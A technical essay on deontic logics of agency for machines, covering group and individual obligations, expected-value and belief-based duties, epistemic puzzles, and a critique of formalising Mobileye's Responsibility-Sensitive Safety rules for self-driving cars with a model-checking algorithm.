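The second-best choice also happens to suit this game. If each player started with four shoes under the same scoring, a selfish player's second-best choice would be to give one and an altruist's to give three. Two selfish players or two altruists would then get 5 points each, but they would get 6 each if both gave two.

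A group obligation captures the problem better. Suppose that one combination of choices dominates another when it is at least as good for both players and better for one. The only dominated combinations are the two in which each player gets 2 points. If a group ought to ensure whatever all its undominated actions guarantee, as in Horty's logic, then the pair ought to avoid both. But each player ought to keep both shoes, and if both players do so, the pair violates its group obligation. This conflict could not arise with a shared value, because some best group action would consist entirely of individually optimal actions.

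Regan and Jackson's principle also fails when the players don't share a value, even from a later standpoint. For example, if each player gives one shoe, the pair's action is undominated, but each player could have done better for itself by giving none.

If the players are robots that belong to one company, the company can restore a shared value by adding up their points. Keeping both shoes then no longer dominates. Depending on whether the other robot gives none, one or two, keeping both produces a total of 4, 5 or 6, giving one produces 5, 6 or 5, and giving two produces 6, 5 or 4. The pair ought to reach a total of 6, either by each giving one shoe or by one robot giving both and the other none. Because no action dominates, neither robot has an individual duty to give any particular number. If the company instead scores each outcome by the points of the worse-off robot, the pair ought to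 give one shoe each, but neither robot has an individual duty to do so. With a shared value, the robots no longer have a conflict of interest, but they still have the same coordination problem as Whiff and Poof.

Two competing companies have no obvious common score. Bartha suggests that for such cases the framework could model contractarian theories, which base duties on what agents with different interests could agree to.

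### Do group duties reduce to individual ones?

A designer might hope to replace a group duty with a sufficiently detailed list of individual duties. Later logicians studied whether this is possible in a simplified setting called deontic games. In these games, all agents receive the same payoff, which is 1 if their combination of actions is permissible and 0 if it is forbidden (van de Putte, 2019, *It Takes Two to Tango*). Van de Putte concedes that this setting is arguably too simple for real coordination problems.

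*Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency* (Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte, 2020) compares twenty-seven formal languages for describing such games. The languages differ in whether they can express what individuals and groups do, what they ought to do, and whether their actions are admissible (undominated). The paper proves that some statements about group obligations are not equivalent to any statement about individual obligations, even if the language can also describe what groups do together.

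Proofs of this kind use two models that agree on every statement in the poorer language but disagree on a statement in the richer one. Swapping the 10 and the 6 in the two-button case gives a simple example of two such models. The agents have the same choices in both models, with the same effects on the buttons. Neither agent has a dominated action in either model, so their individual duties are also the same. The agents together ought to push in one model and refrain in the other, but no list of individual duties can distinguish the two models.

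Tamminga and colleagues report a proof that "the group performs an admissible action" can't be translated into a statement about individuals, no matter which consistent set of general laws about individuals we assume. *Conditional expressivity and collective deontic admissibility* develops the idea further and notes that well-known results about group knowledge are weaker. They also show that one language can't express what another can, but they don't show that this remains true when such laws are assumed.

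Tamminga and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the view that facts about groups reduce to facts about individuals. Its defenders could propose different models or define the obligations differently. The result is also less of an obstacle for designers than it sounds, because software can compute the group's duty directly from the individuals' choices and the value of each combination. However, a specification that lists only individual duties omits information the designer needs, and one that also mentions groups can run into the undecidability of group logics.

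### Machines that are not independent

Horty notes that Regan required the two agents' choices to be independent but not necessarily simultaneous, whereas Horty uses simultaneity to guarantee independence. Turrini and colleagues treat simultaneity as a way to represent players who don't know what the others have chosen. Two strangers in separate rooms make choices that are both simultaneous and independent, but machines' choices can have one property without the other.

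Two robots that run the same deterministic program on the same inputs always do the same thing. If Whiff and Poof are such robots, they will never choose differently, but DAU requires the model to include histories in which they do. Deleting those histories still wouldn't give Whiff a duty to push. If Poof pushes, no history remains in which Whiff refrains, so Whiff's two actions trivially tie. They also tie if Poof refrains, because no history remains in which Whiff pushes. Neither action therefore dominates the other.

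Treating the choice of program as one action that settles what both robots do gives the designer a useful answer. A program that makes both robots push produces a value of 10, and one that makes both refrain produces 6, so the designer ought to install the first. In the shoes game, identical robots always give the same number of shoes. Each gets 3 points if both give one shoe and 2 points otherwise, so a designer who cares about either robot should make both give one.

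This treatment relies on the copies behaving identically. A dirty sensor or failed motor can make two copies act differently, so a safety analysis must still include the outcomes in which only one robot pushes.

Identical software can also remove an ability that a group has in DAU. Suppose two robots share a radio channel, and a message gets through only if exactly one of them transmits. In DAU every combination of choices is possible, so the pair can ensure that exactly one transmits and may have a duty to do so. But two identical robots with identical inputs will either both transmit or both stay silent. The designer has to give them something that differs, such as a serial number, before they can fulfil such a duty.

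Communication is another problem for DAU, because a promise matters only when it removes options. If Poof sends the message "I will push" but can still refrain, every combination remains possible and Whiff's duties don't change. If the message also locks Poof's button down, Whiff ought to push. McNamara makes a similar complaint about Horty's treatment of Fred and Ginger. On Horty's account, Fred cannot see to it that they dance, because Ginger could refuse, but McNamara asks whether Fred couldn't bring the dance about just by inviting her.

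*Doing Our Best* (Hayward 2023) raises a further difficulty for moral agents in general, which also applies to machines that predict each other. What an agent can achieve often depends on what others will do, which depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Moral guidance therefore cannot treat other agents' behaviour as fixed, because the guidance helps to shape it. If Whiff and Poof each predict that the other will push, both push, and if each predicts that the other will refrain, both refrain. The predictions come true either way, so accurate prediction prevents a mismatch but doesn't favour the outcome worth 10 over the one worth 6.

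Hayward argues that altruists who each follow their individual reasons often do worse than they would by following "team-reasons", which concern what they should do together. On this view, utilitarians should accept both kinds of reason as fundamental and reject act utilitarianism. A machine built to follow team-reasons would find the best combination of actions and do its part, so two such machines would both push.

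A machine that follows team reasons does badly if its partner doesn't follow them. Suppose Poof comes from another manufacturer and pushes with probability *p*, whatever Whiff does. Whiff's expected value is then 10*p* for pushing and 6(1 − *p*) for refraining, so pushing is better only when *p* is above 3/8. Since DAU ignores probabilities, it gives Whiff no duty to push, however high *p* is.

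## Probability and what the agent knows

Under expected act utilitarianism (EAU), Whiff does have a duty to push once Poof is likely enough to push too. EAU keeps DAU's trees and definition of duty, so an agent still ought to ensure whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. It changes only how the agent ranks its actions.

### Ranking actions by expected value

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced EAU, which adds probabilities to the tree. For each action *K* at a moment *m*, the model gives the probability $Pr_\alpha(m'|m)$ of reaching each possible next moment *m′*. These probabilities account for the weather, mechanical faults and other agents' behaviour, so EAU no longer compares actions case by case.

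The calculation runs backwards from the end of the tree. Once no later choice can affect the expected value, an action is worth the average of its histories, weighted by their probabilities:

$$Q(K) = \sum_{h \in K} Pr_\alpha(h|m) \cdot \mathit{Value}(h)$$

At earlier moments, the agent takes each moment to which *K* might lead, finds the value of the best action there, and averages:

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m' \in M'_K} Pr_\alpha(m'|m) \max_{K' \in \mathit{Choice}^{m'}_\alpha} Q(K')$$

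Here $M'_K$ is the set of moments that can directly follow *K*. The optimal actions are those with the highest *Q*, and the expected ought, written ⊗, has the same form as Horty's:

$$m/h \models \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A] \quad\text{iff}\quad K \subseteq |A|_m\ \text{ for every } K \in \mathit{E\text{-}Optimal}^m_\alpha$$

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate this with an agent that can, in effect, gamble now or wait:

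| First action | Second action | Outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble now | None | 10 or 5, at even odds | 7.5 |
| Wait | Take the sure thing | 7 | 7 |
| Wait | Gamble late | 8 (70%) or 4 (30%) | 6.8 |

Waiting is worth 7, the value of the better second action, so the agent ought to gamble now. A sentence B is true after either gamble and false after the sure thing, so the agent also ought to ensure B. Under DAU, the agent has no such duty in this tree. Gambling now has the values {10, 5} and waiting has {7, 8, 4}, so neither dominates, and DAU requires only what is true on all five histories.

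The list of EAU's laws in the 2022 paper contains a slip. It gives "ought implies can" as

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A] \rightarrow [\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon A]$$

which means that the agent does whatever it ought to do. The tree above is a counterexample, because an agent that waits still had a duty to ensure B and doesn't ensure it. The accompanying proof shows only that some available action guarantees A, which is the law that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas intended.

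EAU's optimal actions match those of a Markov decision process (MDP). Let *R*(*s*) be the reward for entering state *s*, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. By a rule due to Richard Bellman, the best action is the one that maximises the next reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the possible next states:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{s'} Pr(s'|s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a')\right]$$

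Suppose the value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. EAU then includes rewards from before the present moment, while Bellman's rule counts only future rewards. Both give the same ranking, because all histories through a moment share the same past rewards, and their later rewards all carry the same extra discount. An engineer can therefore find the optimal actions with standard reinforcement learning software. Bellman's rule is also safer to implement, because in a process that never ends a single history usually has probability zero, so EAU's sum over histories no longer works.

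The match also means that an agent which maximises its reward fulfils every EAU duty derived from that reward. A designer who reads these duties may discover that the reward encourages terrible behaviour, but the agent's behaviour will never count as a violation under the logic.

### How much the numbers matter

The duty to ensure B disappears if the sure thing in the tree is worth 7.6 instead of 7, because waiting becomes the better action. It also disappears at exactly 7.5, where the two first actions tie. Errors in the probabilities can have the same effect. With the sure thing at 7, gambling now is the better action only if the chance of getting 10 is above 40%.

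DAU uses only the order of the outcomes, but EAU also uses the gaps between them. If the value of the best outcome falls from 10 to 8.9, all five outcomes keep their order and DAU gives the same result. Under EAU, however, the expected value of gambling now falls to 6.95, so waiting is better. Designers who can confidently rank outcomes may not be able to defend the exact gaps between them.

These distances matter for the car at the stop sign. Braking hard at the line is worth 7, while rolling through is worth 10 if the cyclist doesn't cross and 0 if the cyclist does. In EAU the car has a *duty* to roll through whenever the chance that the cyclist crosses is below 30%. No designer would want that, and the fault is in the values, which make a collision only 7 points worse than a hard stop. If a collision is worth minus a million, the car ought to brake unless the chance is below about three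 in a million. Unlike DAU, EAU can take the severity of a collision into account, but someone has to choose a defensible number for it.

EAU is also demanding. Exact ties are rare when values and probabilities come from measurements, so an agent usually has a single optimal action and a duty to take it, even if the next best action is only a thousandth of a point worse.

A designer can correct for this by treating every action within some margin of the best as optimal. If the value of each history may be wrong by up to δ, the expected value of each action may also be wrong by up to δ, and the difference between two actions by up to 2δ. With a margin of 2δ, the truly best action is always among those that count as optimal, so any duty they all support is correct despite the errors. In the tree, the agent still has a duty to ensure B only if δ is below 0.25. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention a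 small allowance for differences in value, but they use it only to decide when later choices no longer matter.

### Duties with a probability in them

Rare disasters cause two problems for DAU, and EAU needs a different tool for each. The first is that when every action could lead to a tyre burst, no action dominates another. EAU solves this by comparing expected values. If trucks on the slip road hold their speed 99% of the time, yielding has an expected value of 8.01 and merging hard has one of 3.07. A one-in-a-billion chance of a burst worth 0 lowers each value by less than a hundred-millionth, so the car ought to yield.

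The second problem is that no action guarantees that the car reaches the motorway when a burst is possible, so the car has no duty to reach it. EAU deals with this by borrowing formulas from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), an established language for checking systems that involve chance. In PCTL, $P_{\geq 0.999}[A]$ means that A has a probability of at least 0.999. Yielding can guarantee that the car has at least this probability of reaching the motorway, so the car can have a duty to ensure that probability.

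*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies such a formula to a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route. It moves in the direction it chooses only 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. Its designer wants it to keep away from a children's playground, but a strict duty never to enter might be impossible to fulfil. The duty is therefore

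$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon P_{\geq 0.75}[\neg\Diamond\,\mathit{playground}]]$$

or "ensure, with probability at least 0.75, that you never enter the playground".

This formula is stricter than it looks because, while the drone's later choices are open, $P_{\geq 0.75}$ requires a probability of at least 0.75 under *every* policy the drone might follow from then on. A first move away from the playground doesn't guarantee that, because the drone could still turn round and fly there on purpose. The strategic ought avoids this difficulty by considering the drone's whole policy. Replacing "at least 0.75" with "not at most 0.75" makes the formula too weak. It is then true if even one later policy gives a probability above 0.75, so the drone only has to keep a good route available.

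The threshold can come from the model or from the designer. If the drone's best policy avoids the playground 80% of the time, then the drone has a strategic duty to avoid it with probability at least p, for any p up to 0.8. But the reward takes no account of children, so the 0.8 is only a by-product of the map's layout. In the drone example, the designer instead chooses 0.75 and requires the policy to meet it. This has the advantage that people can read an explicit requirement more easily than a reward with extra penalties mixed in. However, nothing in the logic supports 0.75 over 0.99, and 0.75 allows one flight in four to enter the playground.

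Whoever sets the probability thresholds also has to consider how the risk of violations adds up across duties and flights. A drone with ten duties, each fulfilled with probability 0.99, may have up to a 10% chance of violating at least one. If each flight has a 0.99 probability of compliance, a fleet would average about a hundred violations over 10,000 flights. A regulator would care more about these totals than about the figure for one flight.

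Expected value is little help when a disaster is both extremely unlikely and extremely bad. A one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome worth minus a billion lowers an action's value by about 1 point, enough to reverse the ranking in the tree above. No test fleet could drive long enough to measure such a probability even to within a factor of ten, so the car's duty would depend on the least reliable number in the model. A separate limit on the probability of disaster makes the accepted risk explicit, but engineers still have to show that the car stays below it.

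### Ten miners

Some probabilities describe what will happen next, and others describe what an agent doesn't know about the present. EAU as defined above uses only the first kind. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) discusses a case from Derek Parfit that shows why this matters. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and can block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine.

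It seems clear that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. It also seems that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in A or in B, it follows that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the first claim. If the two "if" claims express conditional obligations in DAU's sense, the argument fails, because a conditional obligation becomes unconditional only when its condition is settled.

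But the miners' location *is* settled, even though the rescuers don't know it. A modeller can ignore this and draw the tree as though the location were still open when the rescuers choose. Blocking A is then worth 10 or 0, blocking B 0 or 10, and blocking neither 9 in both cases. No action dominates, so under DAU the rescuers have no duty to choose any particular one. At even odds the expected values are 5, 5 and 9, so under EAU they ought to block neither. This duty holds unless the miners are more than 90% likely to be in one of the shafts. An engineer with only a rough probability can likewise check whether a duty holds across the plausible range.

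In a more accurate tree, the miners chose a shaft earlier, and the rescuers are now at one of two moments. At the moment where the miners are in A, blocking A certainly saves ten people, so the rescuers ought to block A in both DAU and EAU. At the other moment, they ought to block B. Either way, they cannot tell which shaft they ought to block. An ordinary MDP has the same limitation, since it assumes that the agent knows its current state. When that assumption is false, engineers often use a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent keeps a probability for each state it might be in. Applying EAU to those probabilities gives the sensible advice to block neither shaft.

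Bartha's later work on decisions in branching time gives rules for several levels of information. The most cautious rule, the maximin ought, needs no probabilities. If one of two actions dominates the other, the rule selects it, and if neither dominates, the rule selects the one with the better worst outcome. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft, the gambler with $5 ought to keep it, and the car approaching the stop sign ought to brake early. Dominance is checked first because comparing worst outcomes can miss a better action. If a bet paid $10 on heads and $5 on tails while declining always paid $5, the worst outcomes would be equal, but the gambler ought to bet because betting dominates.

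The maximin ought would work well for the stop sign example if rare disasters were impossible. If every action could lead to a tyre burst worth 0, all the worst outcomes are equal and the duties disappear, as in DAU. In McNamara's appointment example, a fatal crash is possible on the road but not at home, so the rule would even oblige you to stay at home.

Bartha's next rule uses probabilities only for well-understood chance devices such as coins and dice, and can work with imprecise values. Suppose that a win on a fair coin is worth at least 9, a loss at least 2, and declining exactly 5. Betting is then worth at least 5.5 on average, so the agent ought to bet, even though the exact value of a win is unknown. A designer who can only give a range for each outcome could compare a machine's actions this way.

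Bartha also allows an agent to choose at random, which is useful against an opponent. EAU never makes randomising the only optimal course, because a random mixture of two actions cannot have a higher expected value than the better of the two. This holds only if the other agent's probabilities are fixed, but a burglar who studies a patrol robot will learn if it always checks the same door first. When two players have directly opposed interests, Bartha ranks random strategies by their lowest expected value against any opposing strategy. If the burglar can enter by either of two equally valuable doors, the robot ought to toss a fair coin to choose between them.

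### Betting on a hidden coin

Horty used three puzzles about a coin to show that an obligation can depend on facts the agent cannot know. In each, the coin has already landed, but the agent can't see it. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent receives for refraining.

| Payment for refraining | Duty in DAU | Duty given what the agent knows |
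|---|---|---|
| 5 | To gamble | None to gamble or to refrain |
| 10 | None to refrain | To refrain |
| 0 | To win | To gamble |

DAU evaluates actions at the agent's actual moment. If refraining pays 5 and the coin shows heads, betting on heads pays 10 and is the only optimal action. If the coin shows tails, the same is true of betting on tails. The agent therefore ought to gamble in either case and can work this out, although half of the possible bets pay nothing. If refraining pays 10, it is clearly the sensible choice, but DAU doesn't require it, because a correct bet pays just as much. If refraining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win but has no action that it knows will win.

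EAU gives the same answers as DAU in all three puzzles. The coin has already landed, so betting on the correct side is worth 10 with certainty.

Horty and Pacuit (2017) respond by adding *action types* to the model in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*. Each action in the tree belongs to a single moment, so betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are two unrelated actions. Horty and Pacuit assign both to the type "bet on heads". One type is better than another if it does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, and better at one or more of them. The agent ought to ensure any result that every optimal type guarantees at all of those moments.

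Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, get the same results without labels. They distinguish an *objective* obligation, which is Horty's original ought, from a *subjective* one. Their models specify which pairs of a moment and a history the agent cannot tell apart. For an action *K* at *m*, let $[K]^{m'}_\alpha$ be the histories through *m′* that the agent cannot distinguish from those in *K*. If *K* is betting on heads, for example, this set contains the histories at the other moment on which the agent also bets on heads. In Ramírez Abarca's version, the ranking is

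$$K \preceq_s K' \quad\text{iff}\quad [K]^{m'}_\alpha \cap S \le [K']^{m'}_\alpha \cap S$$

for every moment *m′* that the agent cannot distinguish from *m*, including *m* itself, and every combination *S* of the other agents' choices there. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that A when every action that is undominated in this ranking guarantees A at all of those moments.

One action dominates another if it is never worse, however the coin lies, and sometimes better. When refraining pays 5, no action dominates another, so all three remain acceptable. When it pays 10, refraining dominates both bets, so the agent subjectively ought to refrain. When it pays nothing, both bets dominate refraining, so the agent ought to gamble but has no subjective duty to win. Similarly, a car whose brakes may have failed without its knowledge can have a subjective duty to apply them, but not to stop.

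An agent always knows its subjective obligations and how to fulfil them. Objective obligations require only that the agent is able to fulfil them, even if it doesn't know how. *Doing without action types* (2020) gives an example of this weaker ability. Someone who can't tell which card is the queen of diamonds is able to pick it, since picking that card is one of the available actions, but doesn't know which action that is.

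Each repair has its own limitations. According to Ramírez Abarca, Horty's version with types allows the agent to know only what is already settled, so it needs a separate operator to express what the agent knowingly does. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca add that the language cannot refer to types, and so cannot express the requirement that moments the agent cannot distinguish offer the same types. Their own approach needs two assumptions. The first is that an agent cannot know more about the outcome than its own action guarantees, which rules out knowing what others are choosing at the same moment. The second is that an agent has the same options at moments it cannot distinguish.

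Ramírez Abarca also proves that any model with types and finitely many actions can be converted into one without types that has the same obligations, provided the subjective ranking ignores the division into cases. An engineer can therefore choose between the two mostly on convenience. Labels are probably more convenient, because a robot's software already has a command called "brake", which is the same whether the road is dry or icy. With either repair, the engineer must still list the situations that the robot's sensors cannot tell apart.

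Neither repair appears to have been used in a machine. Ramírez Abarca's stated aim is to help people design and verify ethical AI, but the work consists of definitions, examples and proofs.

### Acting on beliefs

Subjective obligation doesn't settle the miners case, because none of the three actions dominates. The rescuers have no subjective duty to block a shaft, which is the result Ramírez Abarca wanted, but they also have no subjective duty to leave both open. Deriving a duty to leave both open requires some probability for where the miners are.

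Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a third kind of obligation, the doxastic or belief-based ought. It ranks actions by expected value, using the probabilities the agent assigns to the situations it cannot distinguish. Their example is an anaesthetist whose patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly otherwise. The patient ate an hour before arriving, but the chart wrongly indicates an empty stomach. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the stomach is empty and −1 if it isn't, and withholding it is worth 0.

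The anaesthetist objectively ought to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has eaten. She has no subjective duty either way, because giving it could turn out better or worse than withholding it. But if the chart makes her 90% sure that the patient's stomach is empty, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.8, so by her beliefs she ought to give it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use this to explain why she may not be to blame for the patient's death, even though she caused it.

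With these values, however, she ought to give the anaesthetic even if she is only 51% sure. If a death were worth −99, she would have to be more than 99% sure. An excuse based on a belief-based duty is only as good as the values and probabilities behind it. The logic doesn't require the agent to have good reasons for those probabilities, so an anaesthetist who never read the chart and simply felt confident would have the same excuse.

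The three obligations could still help crash investigators. A car that violated an objective duty to brake but fulfilled its belief-based duty probably had a fault in its sensors or maps. If it violated the belief-based duty as well, the fault is more likely in its planning. Investigators would need a record of the probabilities the car assigned at the time, so designers would have to arrange for one in advance.

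The definition has a flaw that matters for machines that learn from data. It weights each outcome by the probability the agent assigns to it given the action, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen acknowledge that a belief-based duty can then contradict a subjective one. Suppose that if the patient's stomach is empty, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1, and that if it is full, both are worth 0. Giving it is then never worse and sometimes better. Suppose also that the anaesthetist thinks an empty stomach is 10% likely if she gives it and 90% likely if she withholds it. Giving it then has an expected value of 0.2 and withholding it 0.9, so her belief-based duty is to withhold it, even though her choice cannot affect what the patient has already eaten.

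People rarely have beliefs like that, but a machine could easily learn them. Drivers brake hardest when a crash is already likely, so hard braking may correlate with crashes in accident records. A car that took its probabilities straight from those records might conclude that it ought not to brake. Causal decision theory, which Bartha also draws on, avoids this mistake. If the agent's choice cannot influence a fact, the probability of that fact stays the same whichever action the agent takes.

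Machines must also handle events they had ruled out. Ordinary probability theory does not define what an agent should believe after observing an event it gave probability zero. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid this problem by taking conditional probabilities as basic, so a model can specify in advance what the agent would believe after such an event. An anaesthetist who was certain that the patient's stomach was empty, and then learns that the patient has eaten, can conclude that the anaesthetic would kill the patient.

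The best action is often to find out more. If the rescuers could find out by phone which shaft the miners are in, they could save all ten instead of nine, so they ought to call unless the delay would kill at least one miner. Maximising expected value implies this duty as long as the modeller includes the call among the actions and lets later choices depend on the answer. Similarly, a car that can't tell whether the shape ahead is a shadow or a pedestrian may have a duty to slow down until it can.

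## Checking the obligations of a self-driving car

The trees and tables so far have been small enough to work through by hand. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied DAU to two examples from engineering practice, a published set of rules for self-driving cars and a controller that merges onto a highway. They translated the rules into DAU, looked for unwelcome consequences, and wrote software that works out which obligations the controller has.

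### Mobileye's rules

The rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and come from Mobileye, Intel's self-driving division. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed them because test driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours on the road, and the paper aims for a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate statistically would take about thirty billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

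No rule can keep a car out of every accident. On a busy highway a car may have others on all sides, and nothing it does will stop one of them from hitting it. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark, avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the parking lot. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* an accident. It has five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
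3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Each rule comes with mathematics. For rule 1, a car must keep far enough back to stop even in a bad case, in which the car in front brakes hard and the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts. The minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

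where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the most the rear car accelerates during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the least it then brakes, and $b_{\max}$ is the most the front car brakes. A negative result counts as zero. For two cars at 30 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 79 metres.

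If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. If a designer assumed instead that the front car might stop instantly, the gap in the example would grow to 135 metres and traffic could hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose values such as $b_{\max}$.

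*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that cars following RSS don't collide along the direction of the lane, and a way to compile the verified model into Python code for simulations without losing that guarantee. The reason for turning to DAU was to represent the rules as obligations that a car might break, which this kind of proof doesn't do.

### Translating the rules

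Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise only the decisions of the car's high-level planner, such as whether to change lanes, and leave out speeds and distances. They also leave out rules 4 and 5 because they consider them too vague. The one-line versions are too vague, but the Mobileye paper gives detailed definitions for both rules.

They offer two translations of rule 1. With φ for "the car collides with the car ahead", these are

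$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg\varphi] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}\colon \varphi]]$$

The formula on the left is a duty to ensure that there is no collision, and the one on the right is a duty to refrain from deliberately ensuring one. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas preferred the duty to refrain because a car can't meet the stronger duty once a collision is unavoidable. They corrected this in their 2021 version, where the stronger duty lapses at that point because ought implies can.

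The duty to refrain is far too weak for rule 1. A car violates it only by taking an action that makes a collision certain. A car driving two metres behind a lorry at full speed complies, because the lorry might not brake. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a faster, lower-level controller could then prevent the collision, but rule 1 itself was supposed to require this.

The DAU formula for rule 2 means that whenever the car cuts in, it doesn't cut in recklessly. This is logically equivalent to "the car never cuts in recklessly", but the formula doesn't define "reckless". Mobileye defines it in terms of a safe sideways distance. In Mobileye's *Responsibility sensitive safety*, the rule also covers the driver being cut off, who should brake slightly and, if a crash seems imminent, steer away. The DAU formula applies only to the car that cuts in.

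For rule 3, they began with

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg p_\alpha \vee (\text{everyone else gives way to } \alpha)]$$

where $p_\alpha$ means that α proceeds. This is the wording, discussed earlier, under which a skidding car ought to make everyone else yield. Nobody would notice that consequence in the English rule, so formalising it did help, even though their replacement formula doesn't avoid it.

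A bigger problem is that neither formula matches Mobileye's rule, which restrains a driver who has priority. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car has a green light while another car is stuck in the junction. The car with the green light has priority, but it must still brake if it has room to. The rule also allows a driver without priority to merge as long as the approaching car can stop in time. Under the DAU version, that driver has to wait for permission from everyone.

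Cars waiting for permission could bring traffic to a standstill, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a group obligation that some car must get the right of way. Mobileye's version doesn't need this addition, because cars on the priority route can usually drive on as normal.

They also add a sixth rule, based on a passage where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complain that an over-cautious car would block traffic. In 2020 the rule obliged a car trying to change lanes to refrain from deliberately waiting for a perfect gap. In 2021 it became a permission not to wait. The permission fits the passage better, since Mobileye objects to rules that *force* a car to wait.

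### Accidents between other cars

In their case study, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas claim that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others. They give two examples. In one, a car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind has to brake as well, and a third car runs into the second. In the other, a car swerves across two lanes and a startled driver hits somebody else.

Their argument starts from what Mobileye calls star-shape calculations. An RSS car works out its proper response to each nearby car separately and then obeys the strictest limit. They take this to mean that accidents between two other cars are not its concern. Let φ now stand for such an accident, and let [α *dstit*: φ] mean that α facilitates it. They describe the RSS position as allowing α to refrain from refraining from this. But in stit logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

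$$[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}\colon \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}\colon \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}\colon \varphi]]] \equiv [\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}\colon \varphi]$$

They conclude that RSS allows α to facilitate the accident.

The formula for facilitating an accident is too strong, because it is true only if the accident happens on every history that α's action leaves open. In the braking example, the third driver might brake in time, and in the swerving example, the other driver might not be startled. If the tree contains even one history without the accident, α doesn't see to it that the accident happens, and the formula is false. The formula would be true of a car that shoves another into oncoming traffic, but that car causes the accident rather than just facilitating it.

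The argument also doesn't need the equivalence. If refraining from refraining is the same as doing, then "RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining" already means that RSS allows the action. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on how one reads RSS, and the cited remarks are about computation. In them, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that limits worked out pair by pair never contradict each other, so the car needn't consider all its neighbours at once. If they had also required a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

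Still, the conclusion is roughly right. All the RSS limits concern a car's distance from its own neighbours. Even the formal version of rule 5, about not causing another accident, requires only that the evading car keep its proper distance from each of the others. If every driver followed the rules, there would be no collisions, so a chain reaction can happen only if at least one other driver breaks them, which human drivers often do.

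Mobileye was aware of the gap. Its *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* discusses cars that escape one collision by causing another. It describes an optional principle of "blame transitivity", under which whoever starts a chain of events is responsible for all of it, and says that the company chose to leave the principle out.

Facilitation is hard to express properly in DAU because facilitating an accident seems to mean making it substantially more likely, and DAU has no probabilities. Defining it as leaving an accident possible when another action would have ruled it out is too broad, since almost every car on the road does that.

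### The model-checking algorithm

Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas attach a weight to each transition and choose a rule for combining the weights along a run into a single value, such as the lowest weight, a discounted sum or a long-run average. An action can lead to more than one state, depending on factors the car doesn't control. Unfolding the automaton gives the tree of histories that DAU needs, with one history for each run.

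Their algorithm then determines whether a car in a given state ought to ensure A:

1. For each action available now, build a version of the automaton that has to begin with that action and is unrestricted afterwards.
2. Find the highest and lowest values that its runs can have.
3. Discard any action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
4. Use ordinary model-checking software to test whether every run that begins with a remaining action satisfies A. If so, the car has the obligation.

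On the slip road from earlier, yielding has the range 8 to 9, merging hard 3 to 10, and stopping 2 to 4. The algorithm discards stopping because its highest value, 4, is below yielding's lowest, 8. Both remaining actions get the car onto the motorway without stopping, so the car ought to ensure that outcome. Applying DAU by hand gave the same answer.

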